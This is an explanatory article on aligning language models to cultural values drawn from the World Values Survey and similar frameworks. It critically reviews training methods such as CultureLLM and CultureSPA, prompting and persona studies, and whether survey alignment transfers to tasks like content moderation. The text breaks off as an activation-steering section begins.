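# Aligning language models to survey-derived cultural values for specific tasks

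## What is a survey-derived cultural profile, and what is a downstream task?

A survey-derived cultural profile is a summary of how a country or group answers survey questions about values, such as "How important is family in your life?" To match Turkey's profile, a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has to answer these questions as a typical respondent in Turkey would. A downstream task is a job that somebody wants the model to do other than answering the survey, such as deciding whether a post in Turkish is abusive. A person who knows how much Turks value family may still not know which Turkish insults friends use as jokes.

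In much recent work, researchers take answers from a large values survey and train or instruct a model until its answers come close to those of the target group. A model's survey alignment is how closely its answers match the group's. The researchers then use the adapted model for downstream tasks, such as handling abusive posts, family disputes or requests for advice. Transfer is the extent to which training on one kind of material changes performance on another. Experiments are needed to find out whether survey training transfers to these tasks.

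### What the surveys ask, and whom

Most of this work draws on the World Values Survey (WVS), a repeated international survey of beliefs and values that the political scientist Ronald Inglehart started in 1981. Researchers mainly use its seventh wave, which national teams fielded from 2017. Interviewers, usually face to face, question adults of any citizenship who have lived in a private household in the country for the past six months. Under the rules, the teams should reach an effective sample of 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries of under two million and 1,500 in very large or diverse ones, and translate the questionnaire into every language that at least 15% of the population speaks. In a study of this kind, "Turkey" therefore means the answers that a sample of perhaps one or two thousand people gave some years ago. An eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the University of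 Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey* page.

The survey's questions cover gender, family, religion, poverty, health, security, trust and tolerance. The seventh wave added topics including corruption, migration and moral principles, according to the catalogue of the IHSN, a network for household surveys. Respondents report their general attitudes and are not given a text to judge.

Inglehart and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed part of this material into a map with two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as measuring how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise individual autonomy, tolerance and political participation. A country's position comes from only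 ten indicators, which *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) lists: happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, national pride, and two indices built from other questions, for post-materialism and autonomy.

The arithmetic is simple enough to follow. Analysts code the answers as numbers, put them on a common scale and apply principal component analysis, a technique that finds the weighted sums of the ten answers along which respondents differ most. They keep the two leading sums, PC1 and PC2, and rescale them:

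x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular-rational)

A language model gets a position in the same way. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model answers the ten questions, and the weights computed from human respondents turn its answers into a point. The straight-line distance from that point to a country's point measures misalignment. The question about family is not among the ten, so a model could match Turkey's point exactly and still get that question wrong.

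Two other frameworks are also common. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as conformity and tradition tend to go together and opposites such as power and universalism conflict, so a person's profile is mainly a ranking of the ten by priority. Geert Hofstede's framework describes countries on six dimensions: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, uncertainty avoidance, masculinity (roughly, competition over care), long-term orientation and indulgence. It has its own 24-item questionnaire.

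### The same answers as three different profiles

A survey might ask how important religion is in the respondent's life, with four options coded from 1 ("very important") to 4 ("not at all important"). The figures below are invented.

| Country | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Commonest answer | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1 | 2.0 |
| B | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 1 | 2.0 |
| C | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0% | 2 | 2.0 |

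A profile built from each country's most common answer groups A with B and separates C. It also represents everyone in A as finding religion very important, although 60% chose another answer. The mean makes all three countries identical, and in B it falls on an answer that 10% of people gave. Some researchers split the scale in the middle and record the share in favour. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) does this for a range of WVS topics. This method gives 70% for both A and B and 90% for C, which again hides the disagreement over religion in B.

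Only the full distribution separates all three. To compare a model's distribution with a country's, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used the Wasserstein distance, which counts how much of one distribution one must move, and over how many steps, to obtain the other. Turning A into B means moving 20% of people from option 2 to option 1 and 20% from option 3 to option 4, a distance of 0.4. Their score for one question with N options is

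alignment = 1 − distance / (N − 1)

or 1 − 0.4/3 = 0.87 for A against B. Two rather different countries can thus score close to 0.9 against each other, which is worth remembering when such scores come up for real models. Even the full distribution loses something, because it treats each question separately. It cannot show whether the 30% in B who have no use for religion are also the people who accept divorce, or whether they are mostly young.

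### Fine-tuning, adapters and F1

A common way to move a model towards a profile is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which means training the model further on example inputs paired with desired outputs. The input might be an instruction to answer as a person from country A, followed by the religion question and its four options, and the desired output might be "1". The model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The training procedure computes a penalty, normally the negative logarithm of the probability of the desired output (0.7 if that probability was one half, 2.3 if it was one tenth). It then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to lower the penalty. The result depends on the form of the profile. If every example for country A has the most common answer as its output, the penalty keeps falling until the model outputs "1" every time. If each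 example is an individual respondent's answer, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "1" a probability of 40%.

Changing all of a model's weights takes a lot of computing power, so researchers often keep the original model fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Suppose one layer of the model contains a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, or nearly 16.8 million numbers. LoRA keeps this table unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Together, the thin tables hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many as the original. A developer can keep one base model and swap in a different adapter for each country. Most of the training experiments on cultural values use open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (weights), so their results may not hold for the leading commercial systems,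 which are far larger.

Scoring the downstream task needs a different yardstick from scoring the survey. Suppose that Turkish readers have gone through 1,000 posts and found 100 of them abusive. A model flags 120 posts, and 60 of those are among the readers' 100. Its precision, the share of flagged posts that really are abusive, is 60/120 = 0.50. Its recall, the share of abusive posts that it caught, is 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

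F1 = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60) = 0.55

Accuracy would overstate how well this model detects abuse. It got 900 of the 1,000 posts right, but a program that never flagged anything would do the same and have an F1 of zero for abusive posts. Some studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for abusive posts and the F1 for acceptable ones. Here the F1 for acceptable posts is 0.94 and the macro-F1 is 0.74. Readers therefore have to check whether a study reports macro-F1 or the F1 for abusive posts alone.

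### The leaning that models start with

Researchers adapt models to cultural profiles because an unadapted model already leans toward some cultures' values. The best-known evidence comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, published in PNAS Nexus in 2024. They put the ten map questions to five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, telling each model only that it was an average human being, or a variant of that phrase. On a map of 107 countries and territories, the models' answers resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan.

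Those five models have been superseded, but newer ones lean the same way. Eren and colleagues found that five newer open models, including Llama 4 and Gemma 3, clustered towards the self-expression end of the map. Nguyen and Ahmad tested twelve models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten were in the self-expression half. The other two refused some questions; Llama 3.1 8B, for example, would not answer those on homosexuality or abortion. The ten varied widely on the religious axis, from −1.72 to 3.96, so the models are alike mainly in their emphasis on autonomy and tolerance.

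Exact positions are much less trustworthy. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of the instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved 2.41 units, about the average distance between GPT-4o and a country in the older study. In 49 of 117 cases, the variation in a model's answers across repeated runs and across rewordings added up to more than the variation between models. This is a serious problem for ranking models, but less of a problem for the general finding, since on average both the friendly and the combative tone moved the models further towards self-expression. However, Nguyen and Ahmad asked all their questions in English.

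Longer lists of questions give a similar picture with more exceptions. Liu and colleagues used 144 WVS questions and full distributions for 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came closest to the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and did worst on Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). GPT-5 had the best average of the models they tested, 0.862, which is about what the invented countries A and B score against each other. Rystrøm and colleagues varied the language of the prompt instead of naming a country. Five of six models matched American values better than local ones in Dutch, three did in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. "Western bias" is therefore a fair summary of the average, but it doesn't reliably predict how a particular model will respond in a particular language.

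Naming a country in the prompt does not reliably make a model's answers match that country's scores. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models, asking each to play an average person from each of 20 countries. They divided each country's distance from the average of all countries by the models' distance from that country's true scores, so a figure below 1 means the average was closer to the country than the models' answers were. The United States reached 1.99, Germany 1.13, China 0.87 and Turkey 0.66. Even the five Chinese models matched the United States better than China. The developer's country may still matter, since *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT with the Chinese ErnieBot and found distinct cultural perspectives in the two.

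### Three goals that studies often merge

"Cultural alignment" can refer to at least three different goals for a model, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others.

One use of a survey-derived cultural profile is to simulate respondents, so that a researcher can try out a survey without interviewing anybody. Here the survey itself is the downstream task, and the model should reproduce the spread of answers within a country as well as the average. Current models do this badly. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that simulated answers cluster much more tightly than human ones. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) concludes from European Social Survey data that the model gives a general expectation about the country instead of the attitudes of the person it is meant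 to imitate.

Serving users from a culture is a different task, because each user is one person. If someone in country B asks whether to marry outside the family's religion, a model that reproduces the national distribution will treat religion as very important in six conversations out of ten and as irrelevant in three, regardless of who is asking. The user needs advice that fits their own situation and shows some understanding of what their relatives will think.

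Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, came closer to this goal than the questionnaire studies. He put ten personal dilemmas, such as an arranged marriage or a duty to parents, to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users in ten countries. Two other language models scored the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average, the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS answers from the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria (1.85), while the advice for Japan was 0.43 points more collectivist than the survey answers. The size of these gaps is hard to interpret because a score for a piece of advice and a rescaled survey average are not really on the same scale. The same pattern would also appear if the models ignored the user's country, since their advice would be too individualist where the survey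 average is low and too collectivist in Japan, where it is the highest of the ten. He attributes the Japanese result to outdated stereotypes in the training data, which is possible, but the figures can be explained without them. No users judged the quality of the advice.

Classifying content by local norms is narrower than either of these. The model has to predict the label that readers in the country would give a particular post, and F1 measures how well it does so. Two Turks who disagree about religion, authority and divorce may agree that a post is abusive because both recognise an abusive word in it, while two with identical survey answers may disagree because one thinks the post is a joke. Tao and colleagues warn against assuming that a model's survey answers predict its behaviour in everyday use. Eren and colleagues caution that a shorter distance on the map need not mean appropriate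 behaviour in document analysis or decision support. Neither group tested a task of that kind.

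## How are models trained on survey answers?

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that later researchers adapted and tested. They took 50 World Values Survey questions, paired each with the typical answer from a given culture, added reworded versions of the questions, and fine-tuned a model on the result for about $6. Much of the method's appeal is that survey answers exist even for countries whose languages supply little training text. To explain why this training should improve performance on downstream tasks, Li and colleagues cite the social psychology theory of attitude-behaviour consistency, which they take to mean that people's opinions agree with what they do. If that holds, a model that has learned Turkish opinions should also judge a post more as Turks would.

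### One question through CultureLLM

One WVS item asks whether respondents agree that a main goal in their life has been to make their parents proud. Li and colleagues turned it into a prompt that asks for a single number from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). If the typical answer in Turkey is 1, the first training example for the Turkish model is this prompt with "1" as the desired output. The German model gets the same prompt with Germany's typical answer. For the statement that men make better political leaders than women, the label is "strongly agree" for the Arabic model and "disagree" for the English one.

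Li and colleagues define cultures by language and cover nine: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They averaged answers from Jordan and Iraq for Arabic and from Mexico and Argentina for Spanish, and used answers from the United States for English. A Moroccan user of the Arabic model therefore gets one based on the average of Jordanian and Iraqi answers. Each culture's profile lists 50 typical answers and does not include how much people disagree.

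Fifty examples are too few for fine-tuning, so the researchers create more by rewording the questions. GPT-4 writes several versions of each question that should have the same meaning but a different structure. BERT, an older language model, converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the researchers keep a new sentence only if its list is similar enough to the original's (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction). Five sentences per question become templates in which nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs can be replaced. GPT-4 proposes synonyms that fit the context, the program swaps some of them in at random, and the similarity filter runs again. Each template yields two finished sentences, which makes 50 × 5 × 2 = 500 new examples, or 550 with the originals. Every new sentence keeps the label of the question it came from.

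Rewording can change a question's meaning, as happened with the parents question. One version that passed the filter contains the goal "to bring vanity to my parents", and its template then produced a second sentence about hoping to do so. Someone who wants to make their parents proud may well not want to make them vain, but the label stays the same. Such changes are probably uncommon, since 50 people with a degree-level background in English rated the similarity of 100 pairs of old and new sentences at an average of 4.60 out of 5.

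More fundamentally, rewording adds no information about Turkey. The 550 examples still contain only 50 Turkish answers, and not all of those concern values. Seven of the questions are about how often things such as robberies or street fights happen in the respondent's neighbourhood, and nine are about how often things such as vote-buying or fair counting happen in the country's elections. Two are about religion, and none is about what counts as an insult.

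For the main experiments, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. They made one model per culture and a joint model, CultureLLM-One, trained on all nine sets of examples. The joint model's training data contains the same question with conflicting labels, so each example starts with an instruction such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well". All the training questions were in English. Models trained on translations into the local languages did worse.

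### The gains that CultureLLM reported

Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 existing test sets with 68,607 items in total, mostly social-media posts and comments that human annotators had labelled. The tasks were detecting offensive language, hate speech, threats, toxicity, bias, abuse and spam, and identifying a writer's stance. The survey training included no examples of these tasks. Nearly all scores are macro-F1.

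On average, the culture-specific models beat the original GPT-3.5 by 8.1% and Google's Gemini Pro by 9.5%. They also beat GPT-3.5 by 7.94% when its instructions included a Wikipedia passage about the culture, and they performed about as well as GPT-4. The joint model beat GPT-3.5 by just over 4%. Li and colleagues suspected that answers from different cultures had become mixed up in it. This would be cross-culture interference, in which training for one culture worsens or blurs a model's behaviour for another.

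Later experiments tested the claim, based on these figures, that training a model on 50 reworded survey answers makes it better at moderating content in the culture the answers came from. The scores did rise, but it is much less clear that Turkish or Arab values caused the increase.

Survey training also teaches a model to pick one option and stop. Li and colleagues observed that GPT-3.5 often discussed a post from several angles or replied that it could not judge the writer's intention without context, while the trained models mostly gave a clear verdict. A non-answer gets no credit on a test that accepts only "offensive" or "not offensive". The effect of the rewordings fits this explanation. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Adding 500 rewordings, which contain no new survey answers, improved scores on most tasks, but increasing the number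 to 1,000 lowered scores on all of them.

Li and colleagues also trained versions of Llama-2-70B, an open model, and ran them on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems. The versions for the nine cultures averaged 53.3, against 51.2 for the original model, and the Chinese version reached 56.6. Li and colleagues suggest a hidden relation between cultural data and general reasoning. Practice at answering in a fixed format seems a simpler explanation, and it would raise scores on content moderation too. A good control would be a model trained on the same questions with another country's answers, but Li and colleagues do not report one.

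The gain was also much smaller on the open model, Llama-2-70B, whose average macro-F1 rose from 0.391 to 0.409 with culture-specific training. Random guessing on a balanced test with two labels gives a macro-F1 of about 0.5, so both versions were poor classifiers. Some of the test sets are also odd measures of culture. One of the six for Korean consists of English-language Reddit posts, and the tests for three languages include spam detection, which has little to do with cultural values.

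A smaller test used 65 open questions that GPT-4 had written on the survey's topics. For each question, Gemini Pro judged whether the trained model's answer or GPT-3.5's fit the culture better. The score was the trained model's wins minus GPT-3.5's, divided by 65. Scores ranged from −0.06 for Turkish to 0.62 for Korean, even though Korean was the language with no clear gain in classification. No Koreans or Turks judged the answers, so the result mainly shows that Gemini Pro preferred the trained model's more direct answers.

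### From option numbers to dialogues

A model trained on the label "1" learns how a typical Turk answers a question about parental pride, but not why. *CulturePark* (2024) generates the missing material by having language models play people from different cultures and discuss questions from surveys. One might explain why a parent's approval matters in choosing a career, and the other might object that the choice belongs to the child. The conversations contain norms, opinions and background that questionnaires don't record. The researchers augmented them further to produce 41,000 training examples, which they used to fine-tune a separate model for each culture.

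The tests again centred on content moderation. Across 26 tasks, the trained models outperformed GPT-4 in five cultures and came close to it in the others. They also did better on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. People who used them to learn about a culture learned more effectively and were more satisfied than those who used GPT-4.

If the dialogues help, however, the survey may contribute little to the improvement. It supplies the starting points, but a language model invents everything the "Turkish" speaker says. Unadapted models lean towards self-expression values, and they may portray a traditional Turk as a stereotype. The dialogues also resemble social-media posts in form much more than multiple-choice questions do, which could help with moderation even if the opinions in the dialogues were wrong.

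### CultureSPA and the model's own answers

In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Leng and colleagues (2025) present CultureSPA, a method that relies on what a model already associates with each country and uses no human answers for training. They started from 260 WVS questions on 13 topics, had Llama-3-8B write 1,000 more on each topic, and kept the 12,847 new questions that passed a quality filter. The model then answered every question 19 times, once with no country specified and once as a person from each of 18 countries.

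Xu and colleagues train only on answers that change when the model is prompted to answer as someone from a particular country. If the model picks option 1 by default and option 3 as an Ethiopian, the question enters the training set with "3" as the Ethiopian answer. If it picks option 2 both times, they drop the example. They kept 62,127 examples, about 27% of all the country answers, and trained an adapter on them. Prompts for Asian and African countries changed the most answers, and the prompt for the United States changed very few, as one would expect of a model whose default answers are already close to American values.

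To score a model, Xu and colleagues compared its answers to the WVS questions with the most common answer in each country:

score = 100 × (1 − √(sum of squared differences) / largest possible distance)

Llama-3 averaged 62.29 with no country in the prompt, 66.22 when the prompt named the country, and 68.01 after training. If every question had four options, these scores would correspond to root-mean-square errors of 1.13, 1.01 and 0.96 steps on the scale.

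More than two thirds of the improvement therefore came from the prompt. The 68.01 score came from a variant of CultureSPA in which the model had to consider how the country relates to others while generating its training answers. The plain version reached 67.29. An untrained Llama-3 given the same kind of instruction at test time scored 67.50, so training added about half a point beyond a better prompt. Training helped more on Mistral-7B, another open model, whose score rose from 61.7 with the country named in the prompt to 65.8 after training.

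Selecting the changed answers matters. When Xu and colleagues trained on unchanged answers instead, the model moved closer to countries it already favoured, such as Canada and Britain, and further from those in Asia and Africa. They infer that an answer the model gives regardless of the country tends to reflect its bias, while one that changes with the country tends to be accurate. This is plausible on average, but stereotyped answers also change with the country, so the selection keeps them as readily as accurate ones. Ethiopia's score fell from 61.92 to 60.47 under the plain version, though it rose to 64.44 under the variant.

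The survey contributes little to this method. When the researchers cut the starting questions from 260 to one per topic, the average fell only from 67.29 to 67.28. Training seems to make the model more likely to use associations it already has, which would also explain why a good prompt achieves most of the same improvement.

Here, a joint model for all 18 countries scored slightly higher (67.29) than separate models (66.75). Xu and colleagues think a model learns how cultures differ by seeing many of them side by side. CultureLLM's joint model, however, did worse than its separate ones. The two studies used different base models, training data and tests, so their results don't settle which approach is better. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured cultural alignment only on WVS questions. A joint model could do well on those and still confuse two countries' standards for an insult.

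### Narrower targets in 2026

A national profile may fit some groups within a country much worse than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) therefore looked for the groups that a model represented worst and trained it on those. The researchers divided respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States by sex, age and education, which gave 63 groups large enough to use. They then asked each model 100 times, as a member of each group, how important God is in its life on a scale from 1 to 10. They measured the mismatch as the Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, divided by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

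For Bielik-11B, a Polish model, the five worst groups were all American. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% had answered 10, but the model answered 5 nine times out of ten when it played one of them. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained an adapter on each group's most common answers to 236 other questions, none of them about religion. Training took less than 14 minutes. The distance then fell in all five groups, by 16.8% on average, and from 0.365 to 0.289 for the men described above.

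Czolgowski and Iyasele conclude that the adapter learned how these Americans answer surveys in general, since the training data did not cover religion. But their other results suggest that it simply pushed answers towards higher numbers, and they themselves describe the change as a global shift. The distance for Chinese groups, whose members mostly consider God unimportant, rose by 50.2% on average, and all five of Bielik's worst groups were now Chinese. Slovak groups, whose religiosity is close to the American level, improved by 10.4% without any training on Slovak answers.

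The second model's results give even less reason to think the adapter learned about culture. Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model, did worst on five Chinese groups, because it answered the question about God with 7 or 8 where most people had chosen 1 or 2. After training on those groups' answers to other questions, on topics such as politics and work, its answers moved even further up the scale, and its distance from the groups grew by 13.9% on average. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that the model may be too small, or that its earlier training to give acceptable answers was too strong. If training on some survey questions doesn't improve a model's answers to another, it will probably help even less with judging a post. However, the study didn't test that kind of task, and its evidence on transfer comes from a single question.

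Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, targeted individual values instead of groups. They linked 242 WVS items to Schwartz's ten basic values, so a model's answers produce a score for each value, such as power or tradition. They aimed to move one score to a chosen level, such as 0.85 for tradition, with the least resource-intensive method that works. The options were prompting, step-by-step reasoning, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On Llama-3.2-3B, prompting shifted the power score by 0.165 and supervised fine-tuning by 0.835.

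The apparent case for training weakened when Zhang and colleagues moved to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for safety training. Their scheme had recommended fine-tuning in five of 20 combinations of model and value, but on the new data a prompt was enough in four of those five. This check goes beyond the original survey items, but it measures only how far a value score moves, not how well the model does a downstream task.

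The table compares the five approaches. Only the first two include tests on jobs such as content moderation.

| Method | Source of labels | Form of profile | Test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureLLM, by Li and colleagues | WVS respondents in one or two countries per language | Typical answer to each of 50 questions | 59 test sets, mainly for harmful content; 65 open questions |
| Dialogues, in *CulturePark* | Language models playing people from different cultures | Opinions, norms and reasons in free text | 26 content-moderation tasks; Hofstede's dimensions; a study of human learners |
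| CultureSPA, by Xu and colleagues | The model's own answers when told the country | Answers that change when the prompt names the country | WVS questions, scored against each country's most common answer |
| Training on the worst-fitting groups, by Czolgowski and Iyasele | WVS respondents of one sex, age band and education level | Most common answer to each of 200 or more questions | One WVS question left out of training |
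| Steering single values, by Zhang and colleagues | A target score that the researchers choose | Scores on Schwartz's ten values | WVS items; size of the shift on a safety dataset |

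## How far do prompts and activation steering get without training?

Prompting requires almost no resources, and it works on commercial models whose weights a developer cannot change. For Llama-3, naming the country in the prompt produced more than two thirds of the improvement that CultureSPA achieved with training.

Cultural prompting means instructing a model to answer as, or for, a person from a given culture. Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was an average human being born and living in, for example, Jordan, and then asked the ten map questions. Its average distance from the 107 countries and territories fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer to 71% of them. For Jordan the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland it rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and for Taiwan from 2.40 to 3.94. Naming Finland may lead the model to draw on what writers find distinctive about the country,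 which would exaggerate its differences from others.

Some newer prompts also caution against stereotypes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), for example, prompts the model for the values and norms widely shared in the contemporary culture, "avoiding stereotypes". This instruction doesn't specify which of the model's associations are stereotypes.

### Adding reasoning or survey answers

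*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) tests an anthropological prompt. The prompt lists seven considerations, including the difference between insiders' and outsiders' views, kinship, income, age and place, and then describes a real WVS respondent, such as a married 46-year-old man from Fayoum in Egypt. The model writes a paragraph of reasoning before it answers. With GPT-3.5, the share of answers that exactly matched the Egyptian respondents' rose from 24.4% to 28.4%, and the gaps between social classes narrowed.

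It is unclear how much the anthropology in the framework contributed, because AlKhamissi and colleagues report no comparison with a prompt that simply asked for reasoning. Without the framework, prompting in Arabic instead of English raised exact matches by 5.1 points, slightly more than the framework did in English.

A prompt can also include some of the country's survey answers. In *Self-Alignment*, Choenni and Shutova (2025) turned WVS questions into fill-in-the-blank statements, such as "Religion is _ to me". Before the statement the model had to complete, they put five others filled in with the target country's majority answers. Results were best when the five were those worded most like the test statement. For a statement that immigration increases the risk of terrorism, all five examples were about immigration. They showed Americans disagreeing that it increases crime and agreeing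 that it strengthens cultural diversity, and Llama-3-8B then gave the American majority answer, "disagree".

On 117 of 237 statements in English, Llama-3-8B did not always give the American majority answer. The examples improved its answers on 73% of these and worsened them on 18%. Three other models, tested in Turkish against Turkish majority answers, improved on 57% to 68% of such statements. But the method needs survey questions similar to the one being asked, and the World Values Survey has none similar to a post full of Turkish slang. Choenni and Shutova caution that they did not test realistic conversations and that users rarely ask about values so directly.

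### Four ways to mention a country

In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters how a prompt asks a model to take account of a country. In their English versions, the three prompts said that the user comes from the country ("I am from Jordan"), asked the model to play somebody from there ("Answer as if you are from Jordan"), or asked it to predict what people there would answer ("How do you think someone from Jordan would answer?"). A fourth version translated the question and named no country. They put 101 WVS questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B for 13 pairs of language and country, such as Arabic in Jordan and French in Canada.

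The distance between the model's answer and the distribution of human answers in a country ranges from 0 to 1. A prompt's score is the distance when the model answers in English with no country named, minus the distance when it answers with the prompt. A positive score means that the prompt brought the model's answer closer to the country's answers.

| Model | Language only | User from the country | Persona from the country | Forecast |
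|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Forecasting worked best for three of the four models and tied with the persona for Claude. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, it beat the persona in all 13 language-country pairs. Gemini's score deserves less weight because it gave usable answers to only 79% of the forecasting questions, compared with 97% for GPT-5.4. Many of Gemini's refusals were in Arabic. Translation alone had little effect or made the match worse.

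Even the best prompts left most of the distance between the models' answers and the population's. GPT-5.4's distance fell from 0.343 to 0.270, about a fifth. Some of the remaining distance is unavoidable, because each model gave a single answer and the score compared it with a whole population. In the invented country A, where 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of people chose the four options, the best possible single answer is option 2, and its distance is still 0.27. The scores therefore show which framing works better, but not how close a model is to the lowest possible distance.

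The gains were largest where a country differs from the English-speaking default in well-known ways. Jordan was the best case for three models, and religion was the easiest subject for all four. With forecasting, GPT-5.4 gained 0.187 on questions about religion and science, but only 0.010 for Great Britain and 0.025 for the United States. Qwen's answers moved away from those of both countries. Trust in institutions was difficult to predict, and GPT-5.4 predicted far too much of it in India and too little in China. The predictions seem to reflect a broad picture of each country that is right about religion but often wrong about courts or elections.

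Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that forecasting a person's answer is a different task from playing that person. A model playing a Jordanian may mix its usual answer with what it associates with Jordan, whereas a forecast concerns only the Jordanian's answer. The results partly fit this explanation, since all four models moved furthest from their default answers when forecasting, but Claude's larger changes brought it no closer to the survey answers.

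### What this means for products that use personas

Telling GPT-5.4 which country a user is from moved its survey answers in the wrong direction about as often as in the right one, judging from an average gain of 0.007. A company that puts "the user is from Turkey" in a chatbot's instructions may therefore not get advice that suits Turkish users. That is not necessarily a fault. Someone who mentions being from Jordan hasn't asked the chatbot to profess a belief in God, and Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should. If the company wants the chatbot to know what a user's relatives are likely to think, it should ask for that directly. It could request a forecast of their views first and give it to the chatbot as background, but the experiment did not test this.

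Products that simulate customers or voters have a harder problem because each persona must behave like a particular person. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters answered 42 European Social Survey questions on behalf of real respondents from 30 countries. With only three demographic details in the prompt, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, but adding up to 16 further details, such as income and political orientation, brought no consistent gain. Predictions of individuals' answers were close to worthless, whether the model answered as the respondent or predicted what the respondent would say. A simple average of neighbouring countries' survey results, with no language model, came closer to the true country averages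 than the models did.

Personas can also react too strongly. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) compares how people and simulated respondents change their opinions after reading a slanted news item on subjects such as crime or health care. People's opinions moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average, while demographic personas' opinions moved by 0.64 on a Qwen model and 0.45 on a Gemma model. Personas built around underlying predispositions overreacted less, but their opinions still moved several times as far as people's. A firm that tested a campaign message on such personas would greatly overestimate its effect.

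### Letting a program write the prompt

Since wording matters so much, Eren and colleagues searched for better prompts automatically with DSPy, a toolkit for optimising prompts. One language model proposes instructions, the target model answers the ten map questions under each, and the program keeps the instruction that brings the answers closest, on average, to the countries' positions. They searched on 80% of the countries, tested on the other 20%, and rotated the groups so that every country was in the test set once.

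The table gives average distances for five open models. The hand-written prompt described the model as a citizen of the country. The automatic prompt came from the search method that did best overall, with GPT-OSS 120B proposing the instructions.

| Prompt | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No country | 2.22 | 2.82 | 3.09 | 2.79 | 3.15 |
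| Hand-written | 0.97 | 2.01 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.78 |
| Automatic | 1.35 | 0.82 | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.36 |

The search beat the hand-written prompt on every model except Llama 3.3, out of five tested, and the gain was very large on Llama 4. When a model with only 1 billion parameters proposed the prompts, most of the search's advantage disappeared, except on Llama 4.

The test used new countries but the same ten questions, so an instruction could score well by improving only the answers to those questions, on topics such as petitions, abortion and national pride. Eren and colleagues admit that they did not test whether the gains carry over to tasks such as summarising policy documents. A summary can be culturally slanted because of what it leaves out, which a distance computed from ten multiple-choice answers does not measure.

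### Steering a model from the inside

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to shift its answers. It leaves the weights unchanged but requires access to the model's internals, so it suits open models. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) applied it to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, with Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam as targets.

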